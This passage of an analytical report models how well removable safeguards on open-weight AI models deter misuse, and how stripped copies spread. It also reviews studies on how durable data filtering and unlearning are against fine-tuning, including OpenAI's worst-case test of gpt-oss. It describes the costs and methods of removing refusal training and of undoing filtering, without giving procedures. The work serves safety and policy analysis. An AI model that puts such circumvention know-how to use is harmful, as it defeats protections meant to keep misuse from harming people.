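δ depends only on the ratio of c to M. Commey's baseline δ of 0.62 requires c to be about 0.97M, which assumes that safeguards add nearly as much time as opportunistic misusers were willing to spend on the whole project. That is plausible for someone with an hour to spare. If removal takes half an hour, the average budget must be about 31 minutes.

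### The same barrier, two kinds of misuser

A barrier that adds an hour of work cuts successes by 63% among people whose average budget is one hour, but by only 1% among those whose average is 100 hours. Most populations of would-be misusers presumably include both groups, in which case the barrier's effect also depends on how difficult the task is.

Suppose 1,000 casual misusers have an average budget of one hour and ten committed ones have an average of 100 hours. If the task takes an hour without safeguards, about 368 casual misusers and nearly all ten committed ones succeed. A safeguard that adds an hour reduces the total from 378 to 145, a deterred share of 62%.

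Now suppose the task takes ten hours, with the same people, AI model and safeguards. Almost no casual misuser would last that long even without the barrier, so practically all the successes come from the committed group. The one-hour barrier reduces these from about 9.1 to 9.0, a deterred share of 1.3%.

Removable safeguards should deter the most misuse where the misuse is otherwise quick, such as making a fake nude from a photograph. They should do little against projects that take weeks, because that much work already deters the people the safeguards would have stopped. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, so a developer who applied their definition to an open-weight model would find that an extra hour spent removing safeguards deters almost nobody.

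AI complicates this by shortening the work. If a new model cuts a ten-hour task to one hour, people who would never have finished can now succeed, so the same one-hour barrier could stop far more people. Safeguards might therefore deter a larger share of misuse as models improve, provided that removing them doesn't get easier at the same rate.

### Other time budgets

Nobody has measured how much time would-be misusers are willing to spend, and the exponential distribution is only a guess that makes the algebra easy. The next table compares it with two alternatives that have the same mean of 100 hours. In the first, people's time limits are spread evenly between zero and 200 hours. The second has a heavy tail, so about one person in 120 would spend over 1,000 hours, compared with one in 22,000 under the exponential.

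| Time budgets | 20-hour task, 10-hour barrier | 20-hour task, 100-hour barrier | 150-hour task, 10-hour barrier | 150-hour task, 100-hour barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, up to 200 hours | 6% | 56% | 20% | 100% |
| Exponential | 10% | 63% | 10% | 63% |
| Heavy-tailed | 15% | 70% | 8% | 49% |

(The heavy-tailed case assumes that the share of people willing to spend more than t hours is (1 + t/100)⁻².)

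When everyone's patience has a limit, a barrier works better on hard tasks, because people who attempt them are already near that limit. In the extreme case where everyone has the same budget, a barrier stops either everyone or no one. If patience instead has a heavy tail, with some people willing to persist far longer than most, a barrier works worse on hard tasks, because those still trying after 150 hours would mostly carry on for hundreds more. A heavy tail seems more likely in a population that ranges from bored teenagers to professional criminals.

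The barrier also varies from person to person. A programmer might remove safeguards in two hours, while someone who has never used a command line might need 198. Their average is 100 hours, which would suggest a deterred share of 63% when M is 100. But if the population is split evenly between these two types, the share is only 44%, because the programmers are barely deterred and the deterred share of the others can't exceed 100%. Average removal times therefore tend to overstate deterrence. A study that reports the spread of times across skill levels is more useful than one that reports only a mean.

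### What misusers could manage without the model

The calculation so far assumes that a person can make no progress until the safeguards are removed. But some people can succeed without the AI model, whether or not it has safeguards.

Suppose a project takes 150 hours without the model and 50 hours with an unrestricted version, and time budgets are exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 hours. Without the model, 22% of attempts succeed. The unrestricted model raises the success rate to 61%, and a barrier that adds ten hours lowers it to 55%, which is about 10% fewer successes. The release added only 38 of those 61 percentage points, and the barrier removes 15% of that increase.

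A 100-hour barrier removes all of the uplift, because the misuser would lose as much time to the safeguards as the assistant saves. A longer barrier achieves nothing more, since people would do the project without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer may not need a quantitative model if evading the safeguards clearly takes longer than the assistant saves.

This affects which percentage to use for δ. In Commey's baseline, controlled access leaves only 4% of opportunistic misuse, so nearly all the harm that δ reduces is harm that the release adds. The matching figure in this example is the 15%. A δ of 0.62 would require a barrier of about 50 hours, roughly half of what the simpler formula gives. Like the old method in this example, another unrestricted AI model that can do the same work limits how much harm the new release's safeguards can prevent.

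### Where the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose them so that the errors overstate the risk. For instance, the red team should be more skilled than the novices it represents, and may start with the easiest requests. Overstating the risk makes sense in a safety case, where the danger is approving something harmful. It is less suitable for choosing between open weights with and without safeguards, because overstating the remaining risk understates what the safeguards achieve, and the developer might drop safeguards that were worth their friction. That decision needs a best estimate of E(r) or c, and a range.

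In the model, the number of attempts, a, is the same with no assistant, an unrestricted one or a safeguarded one. But a release could attract people who would otherwise not have tried, and safeguards could discourage some of them before they start. If an AI model's reputation for refusing deters 20% of people from trying, and a ten-hour barrier then stops about 10% of the rest, the total reduction is 28%. A test that measures only how long removal takes would miss most of that reduction. A published removal tool might instead increase attempts by suggesting misuse to people who hadn't thought of it.

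In this model, the assistant and its safeguards affect risk only through time, which leaves out money, skill and fear. Someone may have a free month but be unable to follow the instructions. For that person, c is effectively infinite or includes the time needed to learn. The risk of being reported to the police by the provider of a hosted service could deter people who have plenty of time, but running an open-weight model on their own computer carries no such risk. Removing the safeguards might also damage the open-weight model's other abilities, which would lower the misuser's chance of success even after the c hours are over.

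The model also fixes each person's time budget in advance. An hour of error messages at the start of a project is probably more discouraging than an hour of progress in the middle. If so, a removal barrier would stop more people than its length implies. But people who have already invested a lot may extend their budgets, in which case the barrier would stop fewer. Neither effect appears in E(r), because the red team is paid to continue.

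Independence is the most doubtful assumption for open weights. If one person's success at removing safeguards makes it easier for the next person, as when someone shares a modified copy, c falls for everyone at once. Repeated attempts by the same person cause a smaller version of this problem, because someone who has removed the safeguards for one project doesn't have to spend the effort c again on the next.

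Finally, misusers in the misuse model make a fixed number of requests each day, in the same order with or without safeguards. Real users would probably skip a step that the AI keeps refusing to help with and look elsewhere for the answer. That step would then take them less effort than E(r) implies, unless no other source has the answer.

### Models that multiply actors, attempts, success and harm

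Other researchers start from the attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, estimate yearly damage as

number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

They do this for nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. To get the probability of success, they break each attack into steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network, and multiply the chances of completing each one. The first two factors together correspond to a in the uplift model, and the last to D. The main difference is that attackers' access to AI can change all four factors, whereas Clymer and colleagues let it change only the probability of success.

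One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Without AI, the best guess is that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year and about 10% succeed technically, which gives 200 successful intrusions a year. These inputs are very uncertain. There could plausibly be 1 to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts. The estimate of ten groups is based on a series of rough assumptions about how many of some 700 ransomware affiliates have the right size, targets and methods.

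A one-off barrier matters little to these groups because their projects are so large. Murray and colleagues estimate that an average attempt takes about 4.25 person-days, so 200 attempts take 850 person-days, or 6,800 hours at eight hours a day. If removing safeguards took ten hours, it would add about 0.15% to the year's work, or three minutes per attempt.

All nine scenarios assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's capabilities, either by getting around a hosted model's safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. Murray and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. They propose adding another multiplier for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but say they left it out because determined attackers could apparently reach most capabilities anyway.

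The time-budget calculation offers a way to estimate that multiplier. With exponential budgets, the chance that a person is still trying after c hours is e^(−c/M), which is the same fraction that appeared in the worked example. It should multiply only the harm that AI adds, since attackers who fail to get access can still use their old methods:

risk = risk without AI + e^(−c/M) × (risk with unrestricted AI − risk without AI)

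A single multiplier for all attackers would hide the most important differences between them. Murray and colleagues describe their amateur as having several days and at most $1,000 for an operation, and one of their criminal syndicates as equivalent to ten professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. If those descriptions mean average budgets of 30 and 5,000 hours, a barrier that takes ten hours to overcome removes 28% of the harm AI adds through the amateurs and 0.2% of the harm it adds through the syndicate.

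It would be better still to estimate how safeguards affect each of the four factors separately. Safeguards reduce the number of actors when an amateur gives up, and slightly reduce the number of attempts when a gang loses a day. If removing the safeguards weakens the model, the probability of success or the damage may fall for all actors.

Risk rose most in the amateur phishing scenario with the AI available in October 2025. This is encouraging for removable safeguards, because the attackers in that scenario are also the least patient. However, a model may not identify a request for a convincing business email as harmful. The evidence is also thin. Human experts estimated AI's effects for only the small-business ransomware scenario, and a language model playing five experts supplied the estimates for the others. Where both made estimates, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were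 much larger, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the numbers for decisions.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes the form of release in its estimate of harm. It calculates yearly cyber harm as attack volume times success rate times harm per success, then multiplies the harm from AI by an "exposure" factor. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through a programming interface and less than 1 for more restricted access. For open weights it can exceed 1, because people can copy and modify the model and remove its safeguards. Default safeguards would lower this factor. If weights without safeguards had an exposure of 2 and safeguards deterred a quarter of the harm, the exposure would fall to 1.5.

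In an example from Anterola and colleagues, which uses Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, AI adds about $68 billion of harm a year, and 73% of it comes from phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware. If safeguards prevented half of that low-skill harm and none of the rest, the added harm would fall by 37%. The size of this reduction depends heavily on the 73% share. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the share is a modelling choice, so it is not evidence that low-skill attackers cause most of the damage.

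They also calculate that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require exposure of about 1.5%. If open weights started at an exposure of 100%, safeguards would have to deter 98.5% of all misuse, including misuse by sophisticated adversaries. If attackers' time budgets are exponentially distributed, getting past the safeguards would have to take 4.2 times the average budget. The exposure factors are guesses, and the calculation leaves out defensive uses of AI, which probably makes the target too strict. But even a target ten times looser would require safeguards to deter 85% of misuse, which would take a barrier nearly twice as long as the average budget.

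## Does deterrence last once copies without safeguards circulate?

The main objection to treating the deterred share δ as constant is that copies without safeguards spread. Only the first person has to put in the one-time effort c to remove the safeguards. Everyone else just needs the extra time to find a copy, so δ could be high on the day of release and close to zero a few months later.

Deterrence can drop steeply. Suppose removal takes ten hours and casual misusers have an average time budget of one hour, with budgets again exponentially distributed. Over 99% would give up if each had to remove the safeguards alone, but only 22% would if they could find a stripped copy with an extra 15 minutes of searching. Among people with an average budget of ten hours, the deterred share falls from 63% to 2.5%.

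### How many stripped copies exist

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the newest count of models stripped of their safeguards. Its researchers searched the main site where people share AI models, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, and used a language model to sort the results. They found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 copies for every original.

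Earlier counts are similar. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) by September 2025. 10a Labs also cites a count of about 11,000 from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies the use of such models in cybercrime. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that one popular technique had been used to strip safeguards from over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024.

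None of these counts is exact. Sokhansanj's search keywords included "roleplay", which probably caught some models made for fiction. 10a Labs used a language model to sort its search results and threw out 30% as false matches, but no human checked the sorting. Models stripped of safeguards are a small part of the site, which held over 2 million models in September 2025.

The supply of models stripped of safeguards grew faster after November 2025, when a free tool automated the process. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

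Most stripped models come from a few families. Meta's Llama was the base for about half of the repositories that Sokhansanj found. The share based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 16.6% of the stripped models published before March 2025 to 32.1% of those published later. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen because it is popular, not because it is Chinese. The share based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suspects that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove, but people may have lost interest in Phi for other reasons.

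The stripped copies mostly work as their publishers intend. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe prompts, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models.

Copies without safeguards can appear within days of a model's release. According to a blog post by the company Engenious, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B with safeguards on Friday 14 August 2026. Somebody published a copy without them on Saturday, and a version for home computers followed on Sunday. By Monday the first copy had 4,285 downloads. This is a single case from a weak source, but *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) also reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works on terrorists' use of technology.

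### What downloads cannot show

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of models stripped of safeguards, with no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. That total is not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of one ordinary small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the stripped-model downloads.

The number of users could be much lower or higher than the number of downloads. Somebody who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine every morning may download it each time. But a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and people can pass copies around without using the site.

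Casual misusers would mostly want compressed versions, which Sokhansanj estimates made up 10.1% of downloads. But a single account had 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs identifies the same account as the largest publisher of compressed versions. The 10.1% figure is therefore probably an undercount caused by missing labels in the data.

Downloads don't show intent either. 10a Labs found somewhat better evidence of it by examining 1,643 published applications that use, recommend or default to models stripped of safeguards. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and generating malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the most common type. The existence of a malicious application doesn't show that anyone used it to hurt someone.

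Evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. NPR found people on social media who said they had made pornography with models stripped of safeguards, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives. It also reported legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Because people run these models on their own computers, nobody can see what share of use is harmful.

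### Switching to another model

A deterred user can also switch to a different model whose default safeguards allow the request. Safeguards vary enough between models to make switching worthwhile. One of the five unmodified models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 39% of the unsafe prompts, and each of the other four complied with 18% or fewer.

Safeguards in leading open-weight models do little to block hacking tasks. They hardly interfered when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations.

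If safeguards deter 62% of the misuse of one model, but half of the people they deter get the same help from another model, total misuse falls by only 31%. A release calculation should count this loss only once. Commey's m_O is the misuse that safeguards could prevent, so an analyst who has already excluded people with an adequate substitute from m_O shouldn't also lower δ because of them.

For the most advanced capabilities there may be no adequate substitute at first. From the same tests, AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,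 which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

The estimate is based on only two open-weight models, and AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The simulations also have no active defenders. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The result covers only hacking, and AISI says it doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. It is also unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. Epoch AI, using a different index, put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

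Somebody refused by the best hosted model has to wait roughly four to seven months for an open-weight model with the same hacking ability. The safeguards on an open-weight model may matter for less time than that, because people can switch to the next open release. Kimi K3 appeared the month after GLM-5.2 and reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

### A calculation with fading deterrence

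This reference's own calculation lets Commey's constant δ fade. Suppose δ starts at its baseline of 0.62 and shrinks by a constant proportion, at rate ν a year, so that after t years it is δe^(−νt). Giving later years less weight, at the discount rate ρ, produces an average of

ρ ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) δe^(−νt) dt = δρ/(ρ + ν)

This average can replace δ in the formula that compares open release with and without safeguards. With the baseline numbers and β = 1, safeguards are worth including if they deter at least about 33% of opportunistic misuse. The average drops below that level when ν exceeds about 0.30, that is, when deterrence halves in less than about 2.3 years. Stripped copies appear quickly, so a half-life longer than that seems optimistic.

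But legitimate users can also use copies without safeguards. A security team that gets a refusal from the original model can download a modified one, so friction (f) should fade too. If friction fades at the same rate as deterrence (δ), safeguards remain worthwhile until that rate, ν, reaches about 5.7, which corresponds to a half-life of around six weeks.

The table gives the total value of including safeguards, in Commey's arbitrary units. A negative value means that the developer should leave them out.

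| Half-life of deterrence | Average δ | Value if friction stays constant | Value if friction fades equally fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fades | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 years | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2 years | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| 1 year | 0.21 | −0.22 | 0.15 |
| 6 months | 0.13 | −0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1 month | 0.03 | −0.54 | −0.01 |

Both limits include the doubtful figure of 0.14 for the difference in one-off losses. Without it, the limit on ν falls from 0.30 to 0.18 if friction is constant, and from 5.7 to 0.75 if friction fades. The corresponding half-lives are 3.9 years and 11 months.

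In another respect, the calculation is too unfavorable to safeguards, because it keeps the loss of general benefits, such as privacy and local control, at 0.06 a year forever. If people can recover those benefits by taking a copy without safeguards, this loss should fade too. When all three yearly effects fade together, safeguards never become a net loss at the baseline, though they matter less each year.

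Much depends on who switches first to copies without safeguards. A fraudster may be willing to use a model from an anonymous uploader, while a hospital's security team may have rules against it. If misusers switch quickly and defenders don't, the constant-friction column is closer to the truth, and safeguards mainly hinder defenders.

Deterrence may also level off above zero rather than decay smoothly towards it, because some people give up at the first refusal and never look for another version. If half of the deterrence disappeared immediately and the rest lasted, δ would settle at 0.31, just under the break-even point.

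Finally, the calculation assumes the model stays equally important forever, although better ones will replace it. If all the yearly effects of the release, good and bad, halve every year for that reason, deterrence doesn't need to last as long, and the limit on ν rises from 0.18 to 0.53, a half-life of 1.3 years. This leaves out the doubtful 0.14 and otherwise keeps friction constant.

Nobody has measured ν. Counts of copies without safeguards track how fast the supply grows, but ν depends on how fast would-be misusers find out about the copies and start using them.

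### Finding, running and trusting a copy

Supporters of removable safeguards can reply that a stripped copy still takes effort to use. Some evidence suggests that small inconveniences affect use. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications using stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the supply of stripped models surged, and coincided with the growth of a service that made the models easier to install. One family of stripped models, which that service offered by default, powered 30% of the applications.

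These people could write software, and they still chose what was easiest to install. Casual misusers are probably at least as sensitive to convenience. That supports the idea that many won't look for a copy without safeguards, but it also means that deterrence weakens whenever someone makes such copies easier to find. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, says that running such a copy no longer requires any coding.

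Once copies without safeguards circulate, the only extra work that safeguards create is finding such a copy and deciding whether to trust it, since installing a model takes effort with or without safeguards.

Misusers can't be sure that a copy is trustworthy. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who passes a model along can add harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. Hadley reports that models stripped of safeguards can also perform measurably worse than the originals. In Sokhansanj's tests, about 3% of the stripped models' responses were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none. That loss is small, and the 4,285 downloads of the Qwen copy within days suggest that many people will take the risk.

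### Hardware as a barrier

Many models stripped of their safeguards are small enough to run on a home computer. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, which takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

Kimi K3 is nearly 350 times larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. Commey notes that for anyone without that equipment, being able to download the model is far from being able to use it. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise.

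Expensive hardware puts people off the original model as much as the stripped copy, so it mainly reduces m_O, the amount of opportunistic misuse, and safeguards then have less to prevent. It increases the deterred share, δ, only if it pushes casual users towards hosted versions where the operator has kept the safeguards.

There is some evidence that hosting companies did this in 2025. In October, Sokhansanj found one stripped model among the 529 on a large service that gives access to models from many providers. But other companies specialise in stripped models. 10a Labs describes one that commissioned its own and sells access to it, and The Strategist reports that some services advertise low refusal rates, accept cryptocurrency and promise to keep no logs. Their customers need no hardware beyond a phone or laptop.

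Hadley calls the size of Kimi K3 "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", and that barrier would disappear once somebody hosted a version stripped of its safeguards. Researchers have already removed the safeguards from its predecessor, Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. A stripped K3 might add little for hacking, since the original model attempted what AISI and CAISI asked of it and completed a whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

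The hardware barrier also falls with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI models within a year. If that still holds, hardware requirements delay home users' access to a given level of capability by about a year, even if nobody hosts a model for them.

### Removing copies from hosting sites

Sites can take down copies without safeguards, but removing an original has little effect if others have already repackaged it. One producer's 192 originals, for example, led to about 1,800 compressed copies on other accounts. But three accounts were responsible for 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so a site could remove about half of them by acting against those three.

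The profile of one of the three has already disappeared from the site, along with its models, including 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs says copies of the models survive elsewhere. It collected its data before the removal, so the data can't show whether the removal made the models harder for casual users to find, which is what matters for δ.

The developer of the automated removal tool told NPR that he is preparing to keep it available if large sites ban models stripped of safeguards. Taking down these models could still hinder people who use whatever is easiest to install, at least until copies from a new account are just as convenient. It would also take the copies away from security researchers and other legitimate users, who would again face friction from safeguards.

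## How much effort do safeguards add in tests?

Bengio and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute both point out that anyone with the right skills can remove refusal training from an open-weight model with little effort. The one-off evasion effort c for default safeguards is therefore small, at least for people with those skills. Most of the careful tests have measured durable safeguards, which are meant to survive changes to the weights.

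Researchers measure the effort safeguards add in training steps (small updates to the model's weights) or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Some convert these into computing time or dollars. A would-be misuser cares more about how many days the work takes and whether they could do it at all, but there is much less evidence about either.

### Leaving biology out of the training data

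In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The study is the source of the UK institute's claim that filtering training data works more than ten times better than defences added later. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, the researchers first removed documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons. A simple program flagged the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". The strict version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In the milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, which roughly halved the number removed at that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

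The researchers then tested the models with exam questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version and showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

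The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Defences added after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps, but the filtered models lasted far longer. Training on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model, didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the defences added later.

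Ten thousand steps is still not much work, since it involves about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats it as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost performance, and estimates that a run that long costs about $50 in computing time. This assumes that the attacker has suitable documents and knows how to train a model.

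Collecting the documents could be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection from a project that cost over $200,000, a total that also covered its test questions. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect good material, and that dangerous information could be harder to assemble than their harmless stand-in. But nobody knows how good the material has to be, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data would hold attackers back much.

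### What filtering did not stop

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 biology questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract of a specific scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. One of the defences added after training made them worse at this, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The researchers note that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. This is less reassuring if the hard part is understanding the document.

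Filtering also seems to be better at removing harmful knowledge than at making a model less willing to cause harm. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when a harmful task requires precise facts from a few documents, whereas a model needs no such facts to be abusive. If so, filtering could make it harder to get help with a pathogen but would do little to prevent threatening messages or scam emails, which require only ordinary writing.

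The experiment is a limited guide to current models because the models it tested were weak even among models of their size in 2025, the exam questions measured knowledge rather than practical ability, and a better attack might have succeeded sooner.

### Newer tests of durable safeguards

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They compared this with unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the filtered knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning. Filtering whole documents was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning.

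Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested a method that trains a model against unwanted knowledge in addition to filtering it out. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they removed the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during training, they also used some of the removed text to push the model away from predicting medical writing. A model with about a billion parameters trained this way needed 20 times as much further training as one with filtering alone to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. It also became somewhat worse at biology, a related subject the researchers wanted to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related approach, training models on false biology, and found no convincing benefit over filtering.

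A cost that rises twentyfold can still be small, so the next table gives several results in dollars. The costs for *DETER* are this reference's estimates, based on the computing price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

| Test | Model | Training needed to undo the safeguard | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion parameters, biology | about 305 million tokens | about $50 |
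| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion parameters, proteins | up to 1.4 billion tokens | $47–79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion parameters, medicine | 0.10 million tokens | under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1 billion parameters, medicine | 2.09 million tokens | about 4 cents |

None of these costs includes finding the data, learning how to do the work or paying for failed attempts.

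The second row comes from a different kind of AI model. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to make predictions, such as how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained such models with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viruses but left their other abilities almost unchanged. Further training on the missing data then restored nearly all of the lost performance. Someone trying to undo the filtering would probably have little trouble getting the data, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

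Leading open-weight models are far larger than any of these. Kimi K3, for example, is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The evidence on how durability changes with size is mixed. In the protein models, undoing filtering took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million parameters and between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion, and it also took a larger share of the original training compute. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their text models grew. In *DETER*, the number of tokens needed to undo suppression grew more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly. Extrapolating any of these trends by a factor of 400 would be unwise.

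### Why claims of durability shrink

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined claims that safeguards could survive further training. They found through several case studies that durability is very hard to test well, and that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

Defences also look weaker in independent tests. According to Casper and colleagues, people who develop a defence often report that it survives training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack defences added after training, the best last only several hundred training steps. Some defences last longer but substantially reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

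A developer can test a safeguard against a few kinds of modification, with particular settings and data, but an attacker can keep changing them until something works. A safeguard that holds in nine tests out of ten may therefore provide almost no protection against a patient expert. It could still stop somebody who tries once with the standard settings, so the same test can be informative about δ but misleading about q_S, the capability that sophisticated adversaries gain. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a clearly described attacker and set of conditions. For example, a developer would report that a safeguard "withstood 10,000 steps of training on these documents" instead of just calling it "tamper-resistant".

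The choice of measure can greatly change how much effort a safeguard appears to add. *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* differ by a factor of about 3,000 in how many tokens it took to undo ordinary filtering. Model size can't explain most of that difference. A more likely reason is that *DETER* measured how well a model predicts the text of medical articles, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used questions about facts. A model may quickly relearn to predict medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary.

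Comparisons between safeguards depend just as much on the test. Word-level filtering was 13 times as durable as unlearning in Rathi and Radford's test, but only about 1.5 times as durable in Glarou and Jaggi's later one. Glarou and Jaggi used a smaller model and applied unlearning on top of document filtering.

There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on filtering alone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats training as a channel that carries information from the data into the model's parameters. If a developer removes every harmful document, the mutual information between those documents and the parameters is zero:

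I(D_H; Θ) = 0

Here D_H is the set of harmful documents and Θ the trained parameters. A value of zero means that the parameters contain no information about what was in those particular documents. It doesn't measure how fast the model would learn the material later. Ordinary chemistry and biology may have prepared the model to learn it quickly, just as a chemistry degree helps a student get through a first toxicology textbook much faster. A developer therefore has to test durability by trying to teach the model the missing material, rather than infer it from the quality of the filter.

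### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI studied how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a very capable attacker (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The assumed attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

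The researchers reduced refusals on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, but after modification it scored above human experts.

The million-dollar budget covers both removing refusals and the much larger job of making the model as good as possible at biology and hacking. Even then, the modified model did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on nearly all of the company's own biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold for biology, chemistry and hacking. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

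A test like this estimates q_S, what sophisticated adversaries could gain from the weights. It provides little information about c, the effort that would deter someone less capable. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably would not have the expertise to assemble some of their training data.

OpenAI also checked whether its own data filtering had made a difference. It had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but had not done so for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. Once both models stopped refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues cite this failure as evidence against filtering, but halving the material on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, since a model may still learn the subject from what remains.

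By March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

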